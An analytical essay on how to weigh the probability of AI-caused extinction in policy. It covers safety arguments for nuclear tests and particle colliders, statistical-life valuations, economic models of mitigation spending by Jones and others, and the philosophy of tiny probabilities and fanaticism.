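A government that refuses to name a probability still has to choose a policy, even if it chooses to do nothing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had raised concerns beforehand without large statistical trials to support them. NASA could not put off deciding until it had such trials, because not launching was also a decision.

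Every choice of this kind implies a judgment about the probability of extinction. Suppose that advanced AI would lead to medicines that save 5 million lives a year, so that many more people would die for each year of delay, and that extinction would kill 8 billion people. The table compares three precautions using invented inputs.

| Precaution | Lives lost through delay | Share of the extinction risk removed | Expected lives saved if the risk is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
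| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month of extra testing | 0.4 million | 10% | 0.8 million | 8 million | 80 million | 0.05% |
| A one-year pause | 5 million | 20% | 1.6 million | 16 million | 160 million | 0.3% |
| A fifty-year ban | 250 million | 100% | 8 million | 80 million | 800 million | 3% |

On these assumptions, people who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 10% should both support the extra month of testing, but they should disagree about the pause and the ban. Narrowing the range to between 1% and 10% would settle the argument about the pause but not the one about the ban. A minister who accepts the other assumptions but rejects the testing is acting as if the risk were below 0.05%.

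For a real policy, the hardest column to fill in is the share of the risk removed. A pause might increase the danger, for instance by allowing a less careful developer to catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to make extinction more likely. They may be right, but they also think nobody can estimate the probability of extinction. If that makes the case for restrictions too uncertain to act on, it also leaves little basis for confidence that restrictions would increase the risk.

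They also seem to have their own rough scale. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her 15% estimate optimistic, they objected that it was about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which would put an optimist's figure at around 0.015%.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Extra testing might pass if it also catches ordinary faults. But a precaution whose only benefit is to lower the risk of extinction would always fail, however small its burden, because if the risk is negligible, the burden outweighs the benefit. For such a precaution, following the rule leads to the same decision as assuming that the risk is zero. Their demand for justification is more persuasive for the fifty-year ban, which would burden people the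 most and is the hardest to defend without a reliable estimate.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some experts who think extinction is practically impossible have a detailed argument for it. The philosopher Toby Ord and his colleagues explain why such an argument can rarely justify a very low probability. In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's *Probing the Improbable* (2008), X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the safety argument is sound. The true probability is then:

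P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

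The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term. Bringing the total down to about two in a billion would require a separate argument that the chance of catastrophe is only one in a million if the original argument is flawed, because the original argument cannot show that itself.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers estimating that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The error can lie in the calculation, in the model of the particular situation or in the underlying theory. For example, Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from how quickly it should have cooled, but he did not account for heat from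 radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

Correcting for possible mistakes raises very low risk estimates, lowers very high ones, and hardly affects those in between. Even if a flaw is just as likely to make an estimate too high as too low, a figure of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but it can be too low by much more.

The same calculation works for AI. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at one in a million because AI could never reach people in remote places. If there is a 5% chance that she has missed something, and a 2% chance of extinction in that case, the total is about 0.1%. For someone who is 99% sure of extinction, a 10% chance that her argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of extinction if it is, would lower the total to about 90%. These corrections are guesses, and a forecaster who has already allowed for her own mistakes should not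 correct for them twice. But anyone defending an estimate of one in a million has to show that both her chance of being wrong and the danger if she is wrong are extremely small.

### Could a nuclear test ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists have faced this problem with real experiments. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set the air on fire. The explosion might heat nitrogen nuclei enough to make them fuse, and the heat from that fusion might make more nitrogen fuse, until the reaction spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theoretical work on the bomb at Los Alamos, did a first calculation and found this "incredibly unlikely", as he later told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

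Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test. The argument compares how quickly fusing nitrogen would produce energy with how quickly the hot air would lose energy as radiation (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). The reaction can spread only if the first rate exceeds the second. The physicists deliberately exaggerated how easily nitrogen fuses, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

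The ratio of losses to gains, called the safety factor, was only about 1.6 at its lowest. That was at a temperature above 100 billion degrees, but a nuclear explosion heats the surrounding air to only a few million. When the first bomb went off, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured this in the 1950s and found that they fuse even less readily than the report had assumed.

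The calculation did not produce a probability, although people often quote one. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would have called off the test if the chance of disaster had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the physics that would yield such a number. Bethe told him through a colleague that Compton had probably made the number up and that it was far too high. The figure has also changed in retelling, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is a ninth as large.

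Los Alamos physicists got a different calculation badly wrong in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy, and it released 15. As Ord and colleagues recount, the physicists had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. An error of that size in the atmosphere calculation could have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6. The conclusion was safe because the assumptions were pessimistic and the margin became thin only at temperatures far out of reach.

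### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Particle colliders raised a similar fear. Critics worried that high-energy collisions might create tiny black holes that would swallow the planet, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter.

The main reply is that collisions like those in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) have occurred naturally for billions of years, as cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth. Shortly before the European laboratory CERN switched on the LHC, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays had struck the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. The LHC's two main detectors would record about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions over their lifetime, so the equivalent of the whole program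 had already taken place roughly 100,000 times on Earth alone.

This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered that very dense stars would stop even the fast ones, and those stars still exist. They also expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once, but the argument from dense stars holds even if they were wrong about that. CERN had a panel of 20 outside scientists review the case, and five of them examined it in detail.

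The safety case for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, had more problems. Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* argued that theory alone ruled out any danger, and added that the Moon had survived billions of years of cosmic rays. A second group used astronomical data to put the chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. Kent pointed out that with six billion people on Earth, this limit still allowed 120 expected deaths. The actual risk could have been far lower or zero. But Busza's group had at first described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin, and withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it.

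RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed another flaw in the safety argument. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people whose planets had happened to survive could examine the evidence, so the survival of the Earth and its surroundings was weaker evidence than it seemed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held, but the argument used to justify running the collider for those five years had been faulty.

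Even a good safety case cannot support every low probability estimate. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who wrote the LHC review, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole would cause a disaster. The physicists were far more likely than that to have overlooked something.

### Why there is no such calculation for AI

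Physicists could base their risk estimates on how hot air loses energy and on counts of cosmic rays. Nobody has an equation for whether training will give an AI system a dangerous aim, and there are no past cases of superintelligent AI to learn from.

The physicists could also exaggerate the dangers they were unsure about and still find the risk reassuringly low. The equivalent assumptions for AI would be that a system's aims conflict with human survival and that it is as capable as anyone can imagine. On those assumptions, nothing now known rules out extinction, so nobody can yet put an upper limit on the risk from AI the way physicists did for the colliders. Because the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, this does not show that extinction is likely.

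## How much is a small reduction in the risk worth to people alive today?

By the standards that US agencies use for road safety, lowering the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $10,000 to each American, or $3.4 trillion to the country. That counts only people alive now. How much a government should spend also depends on how much risk each dollar removes. The best-known economic model produces a spending figure far higher than its assumptions support, but some cheap precautions look worthwhile even if the risk is only 0.1%.

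### The value of a statistical life

Economists estimate what saving a life is worth from what people pay to lower small risks to themselves. Imagine that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one of them would survive who would otherwise have died. The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which is the payment divided by the size of the cut in risk:

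$1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10,000,000

The figure is a rate for trading money against small risks. It does not mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

Researchers can estimate what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death by asking them or by observing their choices. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* mentions purchases of bike helmets and smoke alarms, and the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million per statistical life for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. The round figure of $10 million is therefore somewhat low.

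The economist Charles Jones of Stanford University applied this figure to AI. If a life is worth $10 million, then avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth:

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

That is more than a year's US output per person, which Gilson (2026) puts at around $86,000 in an article about Jones's work. The result seems less strange given that the payment protects the rest of a person's life, about 40 years for an average American. Spread over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, it comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year.

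These figures are for the US, but the result would be similar in Europe as a share of income. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, puts both Europe's output per person and its value of a statistical life at about half the US level.

### Jones's model

The simple sum assumes that the payment removes the whole risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, built a model that drops this assumption. Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and considers only how much to spend on making it safer.

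The model follows one typical American. For ten years she divides her income, y, between consumption, c, and mitigation, x, which means anything that lowers the risk. At the end of the ten years, AI either kills everyone or does no harm, and if she survives, she has the rest of her life to enjoy. She chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of her life, and β reduces V slightly because V comes later. The chance of extinction is δ(x), so 1 − δ(x) is her chance of living to enjoy V. Each dollar she moves from consumption to mitigation lowers the first term and raises the second. She should stop when the next dollar would reduce her enjoyment now by as much as it raises the expected value of her future.

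Her choice depends on how quickly spending lowers the risk. Jones assumes:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The first part of the formula is risk that no amount of money can remove. The second part shrinks as people spend more, quickly at first and then more slowly. In words, with Jones's main values:

- δ₀ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything: 1%.
- φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove: half.
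- N is the number of people, so Nx is what they all spend together.
- α is the effectiveness of that spending. Jones sets it by choosing ξ, the share of the removable risk that one full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate: half.
- T is the number of years until the danger arrives: 10. Together, T and ξ make αN about 6.9.
- V starts from $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. It falls to about 120 years once Jones allows for the ten years that will have passed and discounts the future by 1% a year.

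He also assumes that the value of extra consumption falls quickly, so someone who consumes twice as much as another person gets only a quarter of the benefit from one more dollar. The main version gives no weight to future generations.

With these values, spending a year's GDP would halve the removable half of the risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

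### What the model recommends

At a 1% risk, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best annual spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the risk starts at 0.5%. The table shows how the recommendation changes with the risk. The rows for 0.2% and 0.3% come from solving Jones's equation with those values.

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Recommended spending each year | Risk that remains |
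| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.3% | 2.7% of GDP | 0.27% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | 1.20% |

The recommended spending also depends on the other values. At a 1% risk, it falls to 5.9% of GDP if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 7.2% if a year's GDP would eliminate only a fifth of the removable part. It also falls, to 12.5%, if spending is much more effective than Jones assumes, because less money is then needed to eliminate most of the removable risk.

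Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of them and zero in 33%.

The average is of little use to someone who thinks the risk is about 0.1%, because only one run in 20 started with a risk that low. The runs in which it was best to spend nothing are more relevant to her.

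### When the model recommends spending nothing

Mitigation is worth starting only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's model, it does not when:

ξT × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay here means the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP, and equals φ × δ₀ × 120. At a 1% risk, it is 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6. Multiplying this by ξT, which is 0.5 × 10 = 5, gives 3, so some spending is worthwhile. At a 0.1% risk, with everything else unchanged, willingness to pay is 0.06 and the product is 0.3, so the best choice is to spend nothing.

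The cut-off is the risk at which the product equals exactly 1:

5 × 0.5 × δ₀ × 120 = 1, so δ₀ = 1/300, or about 0.33%

This cut-off is slightly too high because ξT is an approximation. The first dollar does more good than the average dollar, and using the exact value of αN, 6.9 instead of 5, lowers the cut-off to about 0.24%.

The cut-off depends heavily on how effective the spending is, the input nobody can measure. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, the cut-off is about 0.1%. If it would eliminate only 20%, the cut-off is about 0.7%. The value of a statistical life matters less. Replacing Jones's $10 million with the Department of Transportation's $13.2 million for 2023, the year of his consumption figure, gives a cut-off of about 0.18%.

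### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

Jones's spending recommendations are too high by his own estimates. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, and it would remove two-thirds of the removable risk. But Jones values removing all of that risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP, so removing two-thirds of it is worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP.

The cause appears to be a mismatch in the model, which bases the reduction in risk on ten years of spending but the cost on a single year of lost consumption.

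Counting all ten years makes safety ten times as expensive, so the risk has to be ten times as large to justify the same spending. The recommended 15.8% of GDP would then apply to a 10% risk, and 8.3% to a 5% risk. The cut-off below which recommended spending is zero would rise from 0.24% to about 2.4%, so it would be zero at Jones's starting point of 1% and in far more than a third of the random runs.

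The 2.4% cut-off is for risk over ten years, whereas most surveys ask about the period to 2100. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is well above the cut-off. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 3% by 2100, which is below the cut-off at about 0.4% per decade if the risk is spread evenly.

None of this affects the value of a statistical life or the simple sum, and either can still be used to test a budget. One percent of US GDP is about $310 billion, so spending 1% a year for ten years would cost $3.1 trillion. At $10 million a life, the spending would have to save 310,000 of the 340 million Americans in expectation to be worth its cost, which means lowering a 1% risk to about 0.91%. On Jones's assumptions, it would lower the risk only to about 0.97%. In slides from August 2025, Jones called a smaller budget of $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify". Over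 ten years, that budget would have to lower a 1% risk to 0.97%, but on his assumptions the risk would fall only to 0.99%.

Both budgets differ from the target by a factor of less than three. Jones had no data for estimating how effective the spending would be and had to assume a value, so either budget could still be right.

### Are the first measures cheaper than the model assumes?

A 0.1% risk of extinction is important, since it means 340,000 expected deaths in the United States alone. The recommended spending is still zero because the model assumes that safety is expensive from the first dollar.

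If a life is valued at $10 million, a safety program that costs $10 billion in total is worthwhile if it saves 1,000 American lives in expectation. If the risk of extinction is 0.1%, the program has to lower it only to 0.0997%, a relative reduction of about 0.3%. On Jones's assumptions, $10 billion would achieve about a thirtieth of that reduction and save 38 lives in expectation, at more than $260 million each.

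His curve is also nearly straight at the start, so the hundredth $10 billion reduces the risk almost as much as the first. Safety spending in other fields rarely works like this, because it makes sense to start with the measures that save the most lives per dollar. A smoke alarm, for example, costs far less per life saved than rebuilding a house in brick. If AI safety has similarly cost-effective measures, such as checking whether an AI model can help to make a virus before releasing it, the first few billion dollars could reduce the risk much more than his curve implies. Some spending would then be worthwhile even at a risk well below either version of the cut-off.

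This works only for measures nobody has taken yet. AI companies already test their models to some extent, so some of the cheapest steps may already have been taken, and the next dollar may reduce the risk less than the first did.

### A cost-benefit test for governments

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley start from a list of measures against nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and ask whether the measures are worth their price. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, far more than a tenth of humanity.

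The estimate of the danger uses Toby Ord's figures for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together, they imply a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% per decade. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion of 9 billion people, an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, which is ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

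Their measures include developing better protective equipment and prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking US missiles off hair-trigger alert, and funding research on AI safety and governance. They expect all of this to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. At most $10 billion would go to AI and most of the rest to pandemic defenses, which would also help against biological weapons made with AI.

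Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to the United States is then:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
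4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit may come only at the end of the decade, this falls to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package easily passes the cost-benefit test, even though the test leaves out benefits to foreigners and future generations. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

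The weak point is the assumption that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but they do not estimate how much each measure would contribute. On their cautious values, the package would cost more than it is worth if it cut the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points.

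They are also much more optimistic than Jones about how much money can reduce the risk. Their package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves in expectation. On Jones's assumptions, the same reduction in the risk of death would cost about $5 trillion, or 13 times as much as their package. Some of the gap may arise because their package uses familiar technologies, such as vaccines and wastewater monitoring, while Jones was trying to put a price on controlling superintelligence.

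The pandemic measures would be worth their cost even without the estimate for global catastrophe. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. They therefore meet Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement that a policy should be worthwhile even if the risk from AI is negligible, but the AI research lacks this kind of support.

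### What would a planner give up for certainty?

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner arrive at much larger numbers. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity at the moment when AI takes over the world's main decisions. In the good outcome, AI serves people's interests and the economy grows many times faster than today. In the bad outcome, AI kills everyone, either immediately or later. Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to be certain of the good outcome.

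The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. The share is about 25% if the economy would grow by 30% a year and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. For a 10% chance of immediate extinction, it is 87.5%. These figures assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as most studies of individuals suggest, the planner would give up almost everything.

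These shares are unsuitable as budgets because they assume the planner can obtain complete safety, which no one can provide. The calculation also includes consumption in the distant future, when everyone now alive will be dead, so it is less useful than Jones's simple sum for estimating what reducing the risk is worth to people today.

Growiec and Prettner also write, misleadingly, that the 10% figure holds even for estimates as low as Yann LeCun's. The calculation behind that figure starts after an AI takeover. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, AI able to do all human work has a 50% chance of arriving and then a 1% chance of taking over, and the overall chance of extinction is only about 0.01%. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at one in 200 has much less reason to pay for protection against what might follow.

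### Does the Covid comparison help?

Jones begins with the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high.

The comparison with Covid is weak. The 4% was lost output, much of which was lost because frightened people stayed at home, and Jones notes that few people think it was the right amount. The pandemic was also short. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that the deaths from Covid were visible and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while neither is true of AI. Chevalier points out that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, whereas a country that makes AI safer protects everyone.

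The comparison with Covid understates the value of reducing extinction risk, because Covid killed mainly old people, who had fewer years to lose, while extinction would kill people of every age. But Jones's case doesn't depend on this comparison, since the value of a statistical life is enough to support it.

Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting it, so a budget of 1% of GDP for AI safety would be large but not unprecedented. But climate change is easier to predict than AI risk, and governments have a better idea of what their spending on it achieves.

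### From small risks to the death of everyone

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. People cannot keep paying at the same rate for large reductions, because they would run out of money. Hammitt, in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, explains that the standard theory predicts a lower value per unit of risk when the reduction is larger. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, found this pattern when they calculated what society should give up to avoid the pandemic. Their answer was 28% of a year's consumption if the disease would kill 0.44% of people and 41% if it would kill 0.81%, so the payment rises by less than half when the risk nearly doubles.

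This is a good reason to doubt the $100,000 figure for a 1% risk. It matters much less for a 0.1% risk, because most Americans could pay $10,000 at about $1,000 a year for ten years. These figures could also be too low, since Hammitt thinks people may value protection more when a risk is dreaded, catastrophic or hard to quantify.

Lashkari and Chevalier both question whether extinction is only as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. For people alive today, it could be worse, because the wage a worker gives up to avoid a dangerous job shows what she would pay to protect her own life but not her children's lives. It could also be less bad, because extinction would leave nobody to grieve, and grief is part of the harm of an ordinary death.

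Chevalier looks for evidence in what governments pay to prevent extinction from another cause, asteroid impacts. The United States has been learning to deflect asteroids since 2015, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless one. She estimates that a program costing about $3 billion lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 lives in expectation at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value Jones uses for a life ten years from now. Yet the program is popular, and only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense.

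Chevalier suggests that people may care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths implies, or that they find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely danger. A third possibility is that asteroid defense cost much less than people would have paid for it, just as someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 might have been willing to pay $200. Low spending shows that people place a low value on safety only if the government could have bought more of it at the same rate and chose not to. Chevalier's calculation assumes that it could, but once NASA has learned how to deflect an asteroid, a second program of the same size may add little.

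Her other concern is that countries may leave the spending to others, since everyone benefits from a safer world whether or not they paid for it. That could explain why governments spend too little, but the protection is still worth just as much to Americans, the only people counted in the calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley.

### What does a dollar of mitigation buy?

Nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The estimates from Shulman and Thornley's package and Jones's model differ by a factor of 13, and neither is backed by data on AI that could settle which is right. At a 1% risk, whether spending is clearly worthwhile or not worthwhile at all depends on which estimate is used.

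Lashkari adds that money may be the wrong unit. Jones treats mitigation as something people can buy without changing how fast AI develops, but most of the proposals Lashkari considered would also affect its development. Jones's model therefore leaves out what people would lose from delay, which may be far more than the salaries of AI testers.

Lashkari also raises the possibility that a government might dislike not knowing the odds and prepare for the worst plausible case. If it is unsure about both the risk of extinction and the remedy, it would have to assume that the risk is high and that no spending can reduce it. It would therefore spend nothing, despite the high risk.

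A more useful response is to find out what works. If $1 billion of research could show whether a $100 billion program would succeed, the research might be worth funding even if the program would probably fail. Suppose the program has a one-in-ten chance of working and would save lives worth $500 billion if it did. Funding it immediately would cost $100 billion for an expected benefit of $50 billion. Doing the research first, and funding the program only if the research shows it would work, would cost $11 billion on average for the same expected benefit.

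## Should very small chances of enormous losses guide decisions?

Very small chances of enormous losses should count for something, but philosophers have found no satisfactory rule for how much. Governments can mostly avoid this problem with AI, because the risk may be as high as a few percent and a government might lower it noticeably. The problem is serious for people who argue that the future is so valuable that even a tiny chance of saving it outweighs almost everything else.

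### The value of future generations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference was between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger. With today's population, killing everyone would mean only 80 million more deaths, or about 1% more. But survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and they might have descendants for millions of years who would never be born if everyone died. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad mentions other losses that philosophers have added, such as the end of every culture and of all art and science.

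Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turned this into an expected-value argument. He assumed that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each of them lives for 100 years, the number of future lives is:

1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶

Lowering the risk of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

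Bostrom also gave a much larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, which includes people living in space and minds running on computers. He allowed it only a 1% chance of being right and considered an even smaller reduction in risk, a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point:

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

His own text gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰. A reader who could not reproduce the figure posted *help me understand this expected value calculation* on a forum. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion, since both numbers are far greater than the 8 billion people alive today.

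A government that followed this reasoning would make decisions that almost nobody could accept. Even on the smaller estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, it should be willing to let half of the world's population die if that lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.00004 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley therefore think that the argument goes too far and that democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They add that many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. One common reason is that people who are never born cannot miss anything. Someone who gives future lives a modest weight can still count them as an extra reason to reduce the risk, beyond protecting people alive today.

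### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Yudkowsky proposed Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that shows how badly expected-value reasoning can go wrong when the stakes have no limit. Two years later Bostrom turned it into a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century philosopher who argued that even a small chance of heaven made it worth believing in God. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. In Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the promised reward is a thousand quadrillion happy days.

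Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the mugger is telling the truth. The offer is then worth 100 happy days in expectation, which is more than he would get from the money in his wallet. If Pascal is more skeptical, the mugger can promise more. Pascal could answer that bigger promises are less believable, but this protects him only if his confidence falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows.

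In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a mugger who uses research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential, rather than claims of magic, to get the money.

### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Philosophers use *fanaticism* for the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough gain is better than any modest gain that is certain. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives the example of someone with $2,000 to donate. One charity would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other does speculative research that might, in the very distant future, allow infinitely many happy lives. Expected-value reasoning favors the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

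This conclusion is hard to avoid, though most people find it absurd. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten if she accepts a 0.1% lower chance of getting them. She agrees, and he keeps repeating the offer.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
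| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than one in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a bargain, yet a woman who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have one of three unattractive features:

- *Recklessness*: it recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
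- *Timidity*: at some point it allows her to refuse a trade that lowers her chance very slightly, however much the reward grows.
- *Non-transitivity*: it ranks each ticket above the one before it, but doesn't rank the last ticket above the first.

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are too poor to refute it. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

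His stronger argument is that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to let decisions depend on events that nobody can influence. Kosonen explains a version of this by Beckstead and Thomas in *Tiny probabilities of great value*. A charity can attempt either a big rescue, with a 50% chance of saving a million people, or a small one, with a 0.1% chance of saving a thousand. The small rescue would work only in circumstances where the big one fails. The charity should obviously attempt the big rescue.

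The argument then adds a distant planet where, whatever the charity does, a thousand people will survive in exactly the circumstances where the big rescue would work. Counting both planets, the big rescue offers a 50% chance of 1,001,000 survivors, and the small rescue a 50.1% chance of 1,000. For some numbers like these, a timid theory must rank the slightly higher chance as better. It then implies that the charity should attempt the small rescue because of people on another planet whom it cannot affect.

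Fanaticism has serious problems too. Kosonen describes a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes *n* tosses, the game creates 2ⁿ happy lives. Its expected value is:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The game's expected value is infinite, so a fanatic values the game more than any result it can produce. Whatever she wins, she would give it up, plus something extra, to play again, and she knows this before she starts. Kosonen considers the debate unresolved.

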